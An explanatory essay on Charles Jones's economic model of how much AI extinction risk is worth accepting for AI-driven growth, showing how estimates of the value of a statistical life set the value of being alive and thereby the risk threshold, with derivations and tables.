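# How the Value Placed on Being Alive Changes the AI Extinction Risk Worth Accepting

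## The choice between growth and extinction risk, and the number behind it

The risk threshold, which economists write as δ*, is the highest probability of human extinction worth accepting for the wealth that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might bring. Machines able to do research could raise economic growth far above the 2% a year that the United States has averaged for a century and a half. Machines more intelligent than humans, pursuing goals that humans did not intend, could also kill everyone. Anyone who finds both forecasts at all credible faces a trade-off, and the threshold is the risk at which the expected gains and losses balance.

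*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford growth economist Charles I. Jones, weighs the growth AI could bring against the risk that it causes human extinction. Jones observes that the two probably go together, since an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to be lethal. In his main table, the highest extinction risk worth accepting ranges from about 2% to about 95%, depending on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, how rich AI makes people and whether it also lengthens their lives. These thresholds also depend on the value of a year of life, which Jones inferred from what people pay to avoid small risks of death.

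### The gamble

Jones imagines a decision-maker, called a social planner, who adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive now and in the future, usually counting later years for somewhat less. The planner can use the AI or forgo it. Without the AI, the economy grows at its ordinary pace and total wellbeing is U₀. Using the AI carries a one-time risk, at the moment of adoption, that everyone dies, with probability δ. If people survive, they become far richer and total wellbeing is U₁.

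Suppose that extinction counts as zero. Using the AI then has an expected worth of (1 − δ) × U₁, and the planner should go ahead if this exceeds U₀. The threshold is the value of δ that makes the two equal:

δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁

If life with AI were 10% better than life without it, the threshold would be 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%. If it were twice as good, the planner would accept a 50% risk of extinction. The threshold depends on how much better life becomes in proportion to how good it would have been without AI, which may be very different from how much richer people become.

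Readers can calculate the threshold, δ*, from assumptions about growth and wellbeing, without estimating how dangerous AI is. They can then compare it with whatever probability of extinction they find believable. Jones did need a figure for the yearly risk in another model in the same paper, about how long to keep a risky AI running. He used 1% and 2%, which he described as "completely made up".

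The set-up also leaves out options a real government could have. Jones acknowledges that spending on safety might lower the risk, and that it might be best to wait while the risk falls. His calculation applies most directly once waiting no longer helps.

### Flow utility and the zero point

Turning riches into wellbeing requires a rule, which economists call a utility function. Jones uses a standard one. Flow utility, u(c), is the wellbeing that a person gets per year from consuming an amount c:

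u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

When γ equals 1, the second term would require division by zero, so the natural logarithm replaces it and u(c) = ū + log c. The planner's totals U₀ and U₁ are sums of this flow over people and years.

The curvature γ (gamma) determines how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. An extra dollar adds c^(−γ) to flow utility, so when a person's consumption doubles, she values the next dollar half as much if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2 and an eighth as much if γ is 3. Economists call these utility functions CRRA, for constant relative risk aversion, because a person's reluctance to risk a given percentage of her consumption stays the same as she gets richer.

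Small differences in γ have large effects once growth becomes extreme. Let consumption today equal 1. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), each doubling of consumption adds about 0.69, so utility can grow without limit. With γ = 2, u(c) = ū − 1/c. The first doubling adds 0.5, the next 0.25, the one after that 0.125, and the total gain from all possible doublings is 1. For any γ above 1, ū is a utility ceiling, the limit that wellbeing per year approaches as consumption grows.

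Most macroeconomists use a γ of 1 or more, and Jones concentrates on that range. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also prefer a value above 1. The parameter usually describes how willing a person is to shift consumption between years. Here it also has to describe how willing humanity is to risk its own end, and Growiec and Prettner warn that this is largely uncharted territory.

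The threshold depends on a ratio, U₀/U₁, which is meaningful only once the zero point is fixed. (Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because the zero of that scale is arbitrary.) Jones sets the value of death at zero. He notes that he could have picked any other number, as long as he kept the same distance between being dead and being alive. Murphy and Topel (2006) also set death at zero when they valued longer lives in *The Value of Health and Longevity*.

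Because the utility of death is set at zero, the formula needs the constant, or intercept, ū. Without it, and with γ = 2, flow utility is −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption. A year of a billionaire's life would rank below being dead, only slightly less far below than a year of a pauper's, and extinction would count as an improvement. The same is true for every γ above 1. Adding a large enough ū raises utility at every level of consumption, so that living at today's standard is better than being dead.

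In most economic problems, adding such a constant to utility makes no difference. A shopper choosing between two baskets of goods makes the same choice if 7 is added to the utility of both. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, explain why the constant matters in decisions about life and death, and credit the point to an earlier economist, Sherwin Rosen. When total wellbeing is flow utility multiplied by years lived, a larger constant makes each additional year worth more without making additional goods worth any more, so people put more weight on living longer. Hall and Jones add that many earlier papers left the constant out and therefore had to keep γ between 0 and 1, where the formula gives positive numbers without it.

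### What people pay to stay alive

Nobody can observe ū directly, so economists infer it from the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total amount people give up for small reductions in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Without the payment, one of them would die, on average. Together they would pay 10,000 × $1,000, so their VSL is $10 million.

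The term "value of a statistical life" (VSL) misleads people. It describes a rate of exchange between money and very small risks of death. As the US Environmental Protection Agency explains in *Mortality Risk Valuation* (2026), a VSL of $10 million does not mean that anyone would pay $10 million to prevent the certain death of a particular person, or would accept that sum in exchange for dying. The agency, which uses the VSL to weigh the costs and benefits of pollution rules, has proposed replacing the term with "value of mortality risk reduction". Estimates vary a good deal between studies, but $10 million is a conventional round figure for the United States.

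Jones converts the $10 million into a yearly amount by assigning it to a 40-year-old with about 40 years left to live, which gives $250,000 for each remaining year. Average consumption per person, in his figures, is about $40,000 a year. Dividing $250,000 by $40,000 gives 6.25, which he rounds to 6. This ratio is the value of being alive, v, and it means a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in it.

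The same quantity has an exact definition in terms of the utility function:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

u(c) is the wellbeing from a year of life, and u′(c) is marginal utility, the wellbeing that one extra dollar adds. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts wellbeing into dollars, and dividing the result by c converts dollars into years of consumption.

A person with v = 6 who faces a 1% chance of losing a year of life would give up about 6% of a year's consumption to remove that chance, or $2,400 if she consumes $40,000 a year. The number v measures the value of the whole year relative to her last dollar of consumption, which is worth the least to her. It does not imply that she would pay six years' consumption for one year of life, which she could not do out of that year's budget. The first few thousand dollars keep her fed and housed, so they matter far more to her than the last few thousand,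 and v includes that extra benefit. If every dollar were worth the same to her, and life had no value beyond the consumption it allowed, v would be exactly 1.

### From v to the intercept

The benchmark v = 6 now determines ū. Measure consumption in units of today's average, so that c = 1. Marginal utility, c^(−γ), is then also 1 whatever the curvature, and both terms in the denominator of v drop out. The value of being alive is simply today's flow utility:

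v = u(1) = ū − 1/(γ−1)

Rearranging gives the intercept:

ū = v + 1/(γ−1)

With v = 6, ū is 6 + 1 = 7 when γ = 2 and 6 + 0.5 = 6.5 when γ = 3. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a summary of Jones's paper for non-economists, gives the same two figures as the upper limits on utility. In the logarithmic case, ū equals v and utility has no upper limit.

One unit of utility is what a year's consumption would be worth if every dollar of it mattered as much as the last dollar does today. An average American's year now yields 6 units, and if γ = 2, no amount of wealth could raise it above 7.

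The intercept ū is therefore fixed once v and γ are chosen. Any error in the VSL, the number of years left or the consumption figure produces an error in ū, and so in the threshold.

### Where the model comes from

Jones based the model on work that economists had done for other purposes. Hall and Jones trace research on what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying back to Thomas Schelling (1968) and Dan Usher (1973). Rosen's *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy* (1988) derived the value of removing a risk at a given age from how people plan their work and spending over a lifetime. Murphy and Topel applied a similar approach to medical progress and estimated that the gains in American life expectancy over the twentieth century were worth more than $1.2 million to a representative person in 2000.

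Hall and Jones used the same curve, with the same constant, to explain why US health spending rose from 5.2% of total resources in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. As people grow richer, a third car adds little, but another year to enjoy what they already own adds as much as ever, so they spend a larger share of their money on staying alive. The AI paper applies this reasoning to a technology that offers more goods at the risk of human extinction.

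In *Life and Growth* (2016), Jones considered dangerous technologies in general and argued that a society might rightly slow its growth as it got richer. Leopold Aschenbrenner extended that framework to extinction risk in 2020. Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* appeared as a working paper in November 2023, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published it as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones cautions that the paper's results neither predict what will happen nor prescribe what to do.

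Jones calculated thresholds for different values of the curvature, the growth that AI brings, the death rate and the weight on the future, but he kept v, the value of being alive, at 6 throughout. He noted that a higher v lowers the threshold when AI brings limitless consumption and leaves death rates unchanged, but he calculated no threshold for any v other than 6.

Jones's later work gives a reason to try other values of v. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) keeps the $10 million value of life but uses 2023 consumption per person, $56,000, which makes an average American's remaining life worth around 180 years of consumption. Spread over the same 40 years, that makes v about 4.5. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025), which Jones co-wrote, puts a closely related factor at nearly 3 on average across countries since 1960. How much extinction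 risk is abundance worth if v is 3, 4.5 or 10?

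## How large is the value of being alive?

Jones's v of 6 depends on the VSL, the years of life left and yearly consumption per person. Economists have estimated the VSL more than a thousand times, and their results differ so widely that they could support a v below 1 or above 10. The other two inputs get less attention but also affect v. Raising consumption from $40,000 to $56,000, as Jones did between his 2023 and 2025 papers, lowers v by more than a quarter.

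### Official values in the United States

The Department of Transportation (DOT) has the most recent figure among federal agencies. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective from March 2026, gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. DOT has used the same method since 2013, so the 56% increase reflects higher prices and incomes rather than new evidence about how people value risk.

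The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relies on older evidence. Its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (EPA, 2024) recommends $10.7 million in 2022 prices, which is a 1990 figure of $4.8 million adjusted for inflation. That figure is based on 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991, 21 from wages and five from surveys that asked people what they would pay for more safety. The estimates range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million, and one 1988 paper by Moore and Viscusi supplied both $5.6 million and $16.35 million. EPA acknowledges that attitudes to risk may have changed since then, and that many of the wage estimates may contain considerable measurement error.

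According to *The Value of Statistical Life* (Banzhaf 2022), EPA proposed an update to this list in 2016 that used 18 newer studies, but its Science Advisory Board asked for substantial revisions and EPA did not adopt it. In January 2026, EPA still recommended the old value on its website. It is unclear how much the agency will use that value. Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, criticizes EPA in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* for leaving the dollar value of health benefits out of its analyses of air pollution rules.

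Banzhaf also converts the agencies' figures to the same 2019 prices, which gives $10.9 million for DOT, $11.2 million for EPA and $10.8 million for the Department of Health and Human Services. The agreement among these figures is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because all three agencies rely mainly on wage comparisons, and any flaw common to those comparisons would affect them all. EPA's estimate is also very uncertain, with a 90% interval from $1.8 million to $26.9 million.

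### Inferring the VSL from wages

A wage-risk study compares the pay of workers whose jobs differ in how often people die doing them. In its simplest form, the researcher fits this equation to data on many workers:

hourly wage = β₀ + β₁ × (fatality rate of the job) + effects of education, region, occupation and so on

The coefficient β₁ is the extra hourly pay associated with each additional death per 100,000 workers per year. If it is 5 cents, someone who works 2,000 hours a year earns an extra $100 for accepting an additional 1-in-100,000 risk of death. A group of 100,000 such workers earns an extra $10 million, and on average one more of them dies, so the VSL is $10 million.

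These studies have the advantage of using real decisions about money. Surveys can reach people outside the labor market, such as the elderly, but what people say they would pay often differs from what they do pay. Economists have also studied seat belts, bicycle helmets and smoke detectors, but most reviews leave those studies out because researchers have to guess at things like how long it takes to buckle a seat belt and what that time is worth.

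In wage studies, some of the extra pay for dangerous jobs may compensate for other drawbacks, such as noise or the chance of a broken leg. The researcher also needs to know how dangerous each job is. Viscusi (2018), in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, found that the choice of fatality data greatly affects the estimates. The best American data come from the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which checks every workplace death against several sources. The median US estimate is $11.1 million among those that use this census and $4.0 million among those that use other fatality data. Errors in a job's recorded danger tend to hide the link between danger and pay, which would explain why poorer data give lower figures.

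Viscusi also found that estimates from samples of nonwhite workers were about $11 million lower than other estimates, which implies that these workers received little or no extra pay for danger. He attributes the gap to the worse job offers they face. If he is right, wage studies reflect both what employers offer and how much workers value their safety, so a low VSL does not necessarily mean that someone places a low value on being alive.

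### Correcting for results that researchers leave out

Suppose the true VSL is $8 million. A small or noisy study might estimate it at $25 million or minus $5 million by chance. The negative estimate would mean that workers accept lower pay for more dangerous work, so a researcher who gets it may well decide that something went wrong and leave it out, while the $25 million estimate gets published. If this happens often, the average of the published estimates will be too high. Economists call this publication selection bias.

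A standard test for selective reporting is to regress the estimates on their standard errors, which measure how far each estimate is likely to stray by chance. Noisy studies have large standard errors. If researchers report everything, noisy studies should come out too high and too low equally often, and their average should match that of precise studies. If researchers suppress low results, noisy studies will give higher estimates on average. The regression detects this pattern, and its prediction for a standard error of zero serves as the corrected VSL.

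Viscusi applied the method to 1,025 estimates from 68 wage studies, which averaged $12.0 million in 2015 prices before correction. When the correction used only the standard errors, the VSL fell to about $0.14 million, 99% below the average. Taken literally, this means a typical worker accepts a 1-in-10,000 risk of death for $14. Viscusi argues that much of the pattern has other causes, because studies differ in their data and in the workers they cover, which affects both the estimate and its standard error. Once he controlled for these differences, the corrected figure rose to $6.3 million. The predicted result was $8.1 million for a study with his preferred design, and $11.4 million for a US study of that kind using the census of workplace deaths.

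Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles had reached a very different answer in 2012. They corrected 39 estimates, one from each study, and obtained a VSL of $1.1 million. Viscusi attributes the difference to how they chose the estimates. Researchers who have to name a single best estimate may pick one that agrees with earlier work, and nobody picks a negative one. When he kept only the best estimate from each of his 68 studies, the corrected VSL fell to $3.5 million, or $4.4 million for US studies with the better fatality data.

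His explanation is plausible, and using all the results makes sense if authors are selective about which ones they present as their best. Still, each choice he made about data and study design after the first regression raised the estimate, from $0.14 million to $11.4 million, and several of the wage studies in this literature are his own. A reader who has more trust in the corrected figure from the best estimates would use a VSL of around $4 million.

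Banzhaf combined the rival reviews. He used his own judgment to give each one a weight, used the weights to pick a review at random, drew a VSL from the range that review supports, and repeated this many times. His central estimate is $8.0 million in 2019 prices, with a 90% interval from $2.4 million to $14.0 million. The reviews' averages ranged from $4.3 million to $13.8 million. His main calculation gave no weight to EPA's old list or to DOT's review, so his estimate is at least partly independent of the official figures.

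### Speed limits and soldiers

Some of the lowest estimates come from decisions in which the danger was large or easy to see. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone studied US states that raised the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour after the federal government allowed it in 1987. They estimated that speeds in those states rose by about 4% and fatality rates by roughly 35%. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each life lost, which at the average hourly wage was worth $1.54 million in 1997 prices, or about $2.9 million in 2023 prices.

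The result is an upper bound. States that raised the speed limit presumably thought the time saved was worth more than the lives lost, so their VSL was at most $1.54 million. This holds only for those states, and it assumes that their governments knew the danger and acted as drivers wished. States that kept the old limit may have valued safety more. The study's estimates of the VSL itself were generally lower, but very imprecise.

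Estimates from soldiers are even lower. In *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life*, Greenberg, Greenstone and colleagues studied 430,000 US Army soldiers who chose whether to re-enlist between 2002 and 2010. Bonuses and the risk of being killed both varied widely, so the researchers could estimate how much money it took to keep soldiers in more dangerous jobs. The average VSL was between $500,000 and $900,000, about a tenth of the usual civilian figure. Soldiers in combat jobs had a lower VSL than those in other jobs, which suggests that people who mind danger less end up in the dangerous roles. Such people are probably also more likely to become soldiers in the first place.

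Kniesner, Sullivan and Viscusi, in *The Military VSL*, recommend that the Defense Department use $11.8 million (in 2021 prices) instead. Their figure comes from the 1,025 labor-market estimates that Viscusi used in 2018, so the dispute is partly over whose choices should count when the government values a soldier's life. A sample of volunteers for a wartime army is a poor guide for a decision about everyone on Earth.

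The soldiers' figure also implies an oddly low v in Jones's model. Spread over 40 years, $900,000 is $22,500 a year, which would make v about 0.4 if yearly consumption is $56,000. A year of life would then be worth less than the goods a person consumes in it. Jones repeats Rosen's argument against this, which is that people would surely give up a year's consumption for a year of life, since they cannot enjoy the consumption without being alive. By this argument v should be at least 1.

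### Consumption and years of life

The v implied by a given VSL depends on the consumption figure. A v of 1 corresponds to a VSL of $1.6 million if annual consumption is $40,000 (40 years × $40,000), and $2.24 million if it is $56,000.

In the 2025 paper, Jones let the VSL vary between $5 million and $15 million. With 40 years of life left, v takes these values:

| VSL | v if consumption is $40,000 | v if consumption is $56,000 |
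|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| $10 million | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| $15 million | 9.4 | 6.7 |

Jones chose $5 million for readers who think existing estimates are too high, and $15 million to allow for some of the benefits of AI, such as longer lives. The reason for the higher figure does not apply to the risk threshold, where v describes life today and any benefits of AI belong in U₁, total wellbeing with AI. Counting them in v as well would overstate the value of life without AI. DOT's $14.2 million is a better reason to consider a VSL near $15 million.

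The VSL and consumption should also come from the same year. Jones's 4.5 combines 2023 consumption with a round VSL of $10 million. DOT's VSL for 2023 is $13.2 million, which gives a v of 5.9, almost the same as Jones's original benchmark. The next table repeats this calculation for the other estimates, converting each VSL to 2023 prices with the consumer price index and dividing it by 40 years and $56,000.

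| Estimate | VSL in 2023 prices | v |
|---|---|---|
| Viscusi, corrected, US studies with the best fatality data | $14.7 million | 6.5 |
| DOT, official value for 2023 | $13.2 million | 5.9 |
| EPA, official value | $11.1 million | 5.0 |
| Viscusi, corrected, all estimates | $10.4 million | 4.6 |
| Banzhaf, central estimate | $9.5 million | 4.3 |
| Viscusi, corrected, best estimates only | $4.5 million | 2.0 |
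| Ashenfelter and Greenstone, speed limits (upper limit) | $2.9 million | 1.3 |

DOT's figure allows for growth in real incomes as well as prices. A similar adjustment would raise the others somewhat, and v with them.

Dividing the VSL by 40 remaining years is also questionable because it assumes that every year is worth the same. EPA says some empirical studies contradict this assumption, and it does not recommend the method. Many wage studies find that the VSL peaks in middle age, while others find that it keeps rising or does not change with age.

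Jones's division also leaves out discounting. If a 40-year-old cares less about more distant years, the $10 million mostly pays for the nearer ones, and each of those must be worth more. At a discount rate of 1% a year, which Jones uses elsewhere in his 2025 paper, 40 years count as about 33, and v rises from 4.5 to 5.4 with consumption of $56,000, or from 6.3 to 7.6 with $40,000. At 3%, 40 years count as about 23, and v is 7.7 or 10.8 respectively. Growth in living standards has a small opposite effect, because it makes later years better than this one. If consumption grows by 2% a year and γ = 2, today's v is about 0.3 lower than the average over the person's remaining years.

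Work on growth and welfare outside the AI debate has used lower values. Adhami and colleagues' factor of nearly 3 is an average over many countries since 1960, most of them poorer than the United States is now. In Jones's model, v is lower where people consume less, so this average is weak evidence about Americans today, but it may be closer to the right value for a planner who counts everyone in the world.

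### Five values for comparison

The thresholds in the following sections use five values of v. Each implies a VSL that depends on the consumption figure, again with 40 years of life left.

| v | VSL at $56,000 | VSL at $40,000 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4.5 million | $3.2 million | Viscusi's correction using only the best estimates; Jones's lowest VSL with consumption of $56,000 |
| 3 | $6.7 million | $4.8 million | Adhami and colleagues' average across countries; Jones's lowest VSL with consumption of $40,000 |
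| 4.5 | $10.1 million | $7.2 million | Jones's 2025 figures; Banzhaf's central estimate; Viscusi's correction using all estimates |
| 6 | $13.4 million | $9.6 million | Jones's 2023 benchmark; DOT's value for 2023 |
| 10 | $22.4 million | $16.0 million | Jones's highest VSL with consumption of $40,000; a $10 million VSL with consumption of $40,000 and 3% discounting |

The values 4.5 and 6 have the most support for the United States, and the choice between them is largely between Banzhaf's summary of the research and the official figures. A v of 2 requires a strong publication bias that Viscusi's analysis of all the estimates does not support, though the speed-limit study also suggests a low v. A v below 2 would have to rest on that study alone or on the evidence from soldiers.

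At the high end, few economists would defend a VSL of $22 million as a central estimate, although it lies well inside EPA's 90% interval. The case for v = 10 depends more on discounting, which can raise v that far even if people pay the same amount for safety. All of these figures come from small risks, and people might value being alive quite differently if the risk were large.

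## How the value of being alive sets the threshold

The effect of v on the threshold is easiest to see if AI brings unlimited consumption at once and the only alternative is life at today's consumption for ever. These assumptions are extreme and make the gamble look more attractive than it would be, because real growth would take time and the economy would keep growing without AI. But under them the planner only has to compare a year of life today with a year of life with unlimited consumption, which gives a short formula for the threshold.

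### Deriving the formula

Suppose AI changes neither the number of people nor how long they live. Population and discounting then multiply the planner's totals, U₀ without AI and U₁ with it, by the same amount, since she discounts later years at the same rate in both. Both factors cancel in the ratio U₀/U₁, so she can work with a single year of one person's life.

Without AI, that person has flow utility u(c₀), where c₀ is today's consumption. With AI, she has unlimited consumption if she survives, and as long as γ is above 1 her flow utility equals the utility ceiling, ū. Extinction still counts as zero. At the risk threshold, the two options are equally good:

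(1 − δ*) × ū = u(c₀)

Dividing both sides by ū and rearranging gives

δ* = 1 − u(c₀)/ū

The fraction u(c₀)/ū is people's current wellbeing as a share of the wellbeing that unlimited wealth could give them. The threshold is one minus this fraction. If the fraction is 90%, the planner should accept an extinction risk of at most 10%.

To bring in v, measure consumption in units of today's average, as before. Then u(c₀) = v and ū = v + 1/(γ−1), so the missing part is 1/(γ−1), and

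δ* = [1/(γ−1)] / [v + 1/(γ−1)]

Multiplying the top and bottom by γ−1 gives the central formula:

δ* = 1 / (1 + (γ−1)v)

The choice of units doesn't affect the threshold. If the planner measured consumption in dollars, the gain from AI and the utility of life today would both change by the same factor.

The numerator of the earlier fraction, 1/(γ−1), is the gain from unlimited wealth. It does not depend on v, because a higher v raises the utility of life today and the utility ceiling by the same amount. A higher v therefore raises the planner's loss from extinction without raising the gain from wealth. Jones had reached the same conclusion in a 2023 talk, according to notes from Markus Academy (2023), a Princeton webinar series.

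### Thresholds for the five values

With γ = 2 and v = 6, unlimited wealth adds 1 unit of utility per year, while extinction removes 6. The risk is therefore worth accepting for the planner only if survival is at least six times as likely as extinction, which means an extinction risk of at most 1/7, or 14.3%.

The table gives the threshold for each value of v, calculated from the formula. It also gives the ceiling ratio, R, which is the utility ceiling divided by flow utility today. An R of 1.17 means the best possible life is 17% better than life now. The threshold is 1 − 1/R.

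| v | R if γ = 2 | δ* if γ = 2 | R if γ = 3 | δ* if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 33% | 1.25 | 20% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 25% | 1.17 | 14% |
| 4.5 | 1.22 | 18% | 1.11 | 10% |
| 6 | 1.17 | 14% | 1.08 | 8% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 9% | 1.05 | 5% |

The values of v with the most support for the United States, 4.5 and 6, give thresholds of 18% and 14% if γ is 2. Raising γ to 3 has a larger effect than moving between these two values of v, cutting both thresholds by nearly half. From the lowest to the highest of the five values, v increases fivefold, while the threshold falls by a factor of 3.7 if γ is 2 and 4.2 if γ is 3.

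These thresholds are higher than Jones's. For unlimited consumption, with v = 6 and γ = 2, Jones reports 7.1%, half the figure in the table, because he assumes that consumption would grow 2% a year without AI. His formula gives 14.3% if that growth is zero.

### How strongly the threshold responds to v

An elasticity measures the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. To find the elasticity of the threshold with respect to v, take the logarithm of the formula:

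log δ* = −log(1 + (γ−1)v)

Differentiating with respect to log v gives

elasticity = −(γ−1)v / (1 + (γ−1)v)

The denominator equals (γ−1)ū and v equals u(c₀), so the elasticity simplifies to −u(c₀)/ū. The fraction u(c₀)/ū is the share of the highest possible utility that people already have, and it equals 1 − δ*, so the elasticity is −(1 − δ*).

With γ = 2 and v = 6, the elasticity is −6/7, or about −0.86, so a 1% increase in v lowers the threshold by about 0.86%, from 14.29% to roughly 14.16%. The elasticity is always between −1 and 0, so an error in v never produces a larger proportional error in the threshold. But the elasticity is close to −1 whenever the threshold is low. With γ = 3 and v = 10, it is −0.95, so the proportional error in the threshold is almost as large as the one in v.

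Halving v slightly less than doubles the threshold. If γ is 2 and v falls from 6 to 3, the threshold rises from 14.3% to 25%, which is 1.75 times as high. The odds of extinction that the planner will accept exactly double, from 1:6 to 1:3, because those odds equal 1/((γ−1)v).

Overestimating v distorts the threshold by more percentage points than underestimating it by the same factor. If the planner uses 6 when v is really 3, her threshold is 10.7 points too low, whereas if she uses 6 when v is really 12, it is 6.6 points too high. A correction for publication bias that halved the VSL would therefore change the threshold more than new evidence that doubled the VSL.

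### An example: $5 million and $15 million

Jones's lowest and highest VSLs, $5 million and $15 million, give a sense of how far the threshold could move within a range one economist thought reasonable.

The first case values a life at $5 million, with 40 years of life left, consumption of $56,000 a year and γ = 2. Each year of life is then worth $5 million / 40 = $125,000, which is 2.23 times annual consumption, so v = 2.23. Flow utility today equals v, and the utility ceiling is 2.23 + 1 = 3.23. The threshold is therefore 1 − 2.23/3.23, or 30.9%. A planner who accepts that risk has a 69.1% chance of a life worth 3.23, which has an expected worth of 2.23, the same as life today.

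With a VSL of $15 million, a year of life is worth $375,000 and v is 6.70. The utility ceiling is 7.70, and the threshold is 1 − 6.70/7.70, or 13.0%. Tripling the VSL from the first case divides the threshold by 2.4.

The same calculation works in dollars. When γ is 2, unlimited wealth adds exactly one year's consumption, $56,000, to the value of each year of life, whatever the VSL. With the lower VSL, the planner risks losing $125,000 a year to gain $56,000. With the higher one, she risks $375,000 for the same $56,000. Over 40 years the gain adds up to $2.24 million, so the threshold for γ = 2 can be written without v:

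δ* = $2.24 million / ($2.24 million + VSL)

Under this formula, a planner who believed that AI carried a 20% risk of extinction should go ahead if the VSL is below about $9 million and refuse if it is above that. Several of the estimates in the previous section are close to $9 million, so her decision could depend on which study she uses.

If γ is 3, unlimited wealth adds only the equivalent of half of annual consumption, or $28,000 a year. The thresholds fall to 18.3% for the lower VSL and 6.9% for the higher one. Using Jones's earlier consumption figure of $40,000 also lowers the thresholds, because it raises v. With that figure and γ = 2, they are 24.2% and 9.6%.

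### Trading v against curvature

In the formula, v and γ−1 appear only as a product, so doubling either has the same effect on the threshold. A threshold of 10% requires the product to be 9, which is true if v = 9 and γ = 2, or if v = 3 and γ = 4. So two people could disagree by a factor of three about the value of being alive and still accept the same risk.

Someone who thinks a 10% threshold is right can therefore keep it at any of the five values of v by choosing a suitable γ. She needs a γ of 5.5 if v is 2, 4 if v is 3, 3 if v is 4.5, 2.5 if v is 6 and 1.9 if v is 10. Jones's tables stop at γ = 3, so if v is 2 or 3 she would have to assume that the value of extra consumption falls much faster than he considered.

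The threshold depends on γ through γ−1, so some changes in curvature matter more than they appear to. Lowering γ from 2 to 1.5 halves γ−1, and with v = 6 it raises the threshold from 14% to 25%, just as lowering v from 6 to 3 would. Near γ = 1, where utility becomes logarithmic and no longer has a ceiling, small changes in γ have large effects. With γ = 1.01 and v = 6, the threshold is 94%. Reaching that threshold with γ = 2 would require a v of 0.06, which means valuing a year of life at about three weeks' consumption.

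The VSL of an average American gives the same v whatever γ is, so it cannot show which γ is right. How the VSL changes with income is more informative. In Jones's model, if a person's consumption rises by 1%, the dollar value she puts on a year of life rises by γ + 1/v percent. *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (Lashkari, 2023), a set of slides responding to Jones's 2025 paper despite their earlier date, compares this with published estimates of 0.5% to 1%. With v = 6, 1/v is about 0.17, so these estimates imply a γ of only 0.3 to 0.8.

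The relation makes some combinations of v and γ less plausible than others, even when they produce the same threshold. With v = 9 and γ = 2, the value of a year of life would rise by 2.1% for each 1% rise in consumption. With v = 3 and γ = 4, it would rise by 4.3%. Both figures are well above the published estimates, the second by much more. Someone who believes v is low and raises γ to keep the threshold at 10% is therefore moving away from the evidence on income.

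Let ε stand for this percentage rise in the value of a year of life. Since γ = ε − 1/v, the threshold formula becomes

δ* = 1 / ((ε − 1)v)

If evidence on income determines ε, and γ adjusts to match it, the threshold is inversely proportional to v. The benchmark values, v = 6 and γ = 2, imply an ε of 2.17. Lowering v to 3 raises the threshold to 28.6% if ε stays at 2.17, or to 25% if γ stays at 2. A smaller ε also raises the threshold. With v = 6, the threshold reaches 100% when ε falls to 1.17, because γ is then 1 and utility no longer has a ceiling.

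All the estimates Lashkari uses are below 1.17. Taken at face value, they mean that utility has no ceiling and that the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for unlimited consumption. However, they come from people with ordinary differences in income, and the threshold depends on utility at levels of consumption that nobody has ever had. Utility could still have a ceiling if curvature is low at today's incomes and increases as people become much richer. Jones's utility function does not allow this, since it keeps γ constant. If γ rose with consumption, δ* = 1 − u(c₀)/ū would still hold, but 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) would not, and the VSL and today's γ would no longer be enough to locate the ceiling.

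### Unlimited wealth and merely great wealth

Unlimited consumption is impossible, but replacing it with a large finite increase changes little once γ is 2. Suppose that AI immediately multiplies everyone's consumption by k. If γ is 2, flow utility rises from v to v + 1 − 1/k, and the threshold is

δ* = (1 − 1/k) / (v + 1 − 1/k)

When γ = 2, doubling consumption gives people half of the gain they would get from unlimited wealth, and a tenfold increase gives them 90% of it. The table shows the thresholds for several increases in consumption, also with γ = 2.

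| v | Consumption doubles | 10 times higher | 55 times higher | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0% | 31.0% | 32.9% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 23.1% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| 4.5 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 17.9% | 18.2% |
| 6 | 7.7% | 13.0% | 14.1% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 8.3% | 8.9% | 9.1% |

Forty years of growth at 10% a year would raise consumption roughly 55-fold. For comparison, Jones says that living standards in the United States today are around 50 times higher than in the least developed countries, and that US income per person has increased about 18-fold since 1870. If consumption rose 18-fold overnight, the threshold would be 13.6% with v = 6, less than a percentage point below the threshold for unlimited wealth. With γ = 3, the threshold for a 55-fold increase is 7.7%, the same to one decimal place as for unlimited wealth. With logarithmic utility, a 55-fold increase would justify a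 risk of 40%, and further increases would keep raising the threshold.

In the SIEPR article, Jones says that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity", the point at which growth becomes infinite. The table supports this on the amount of wealth, but the time it takes to get rich also matters.

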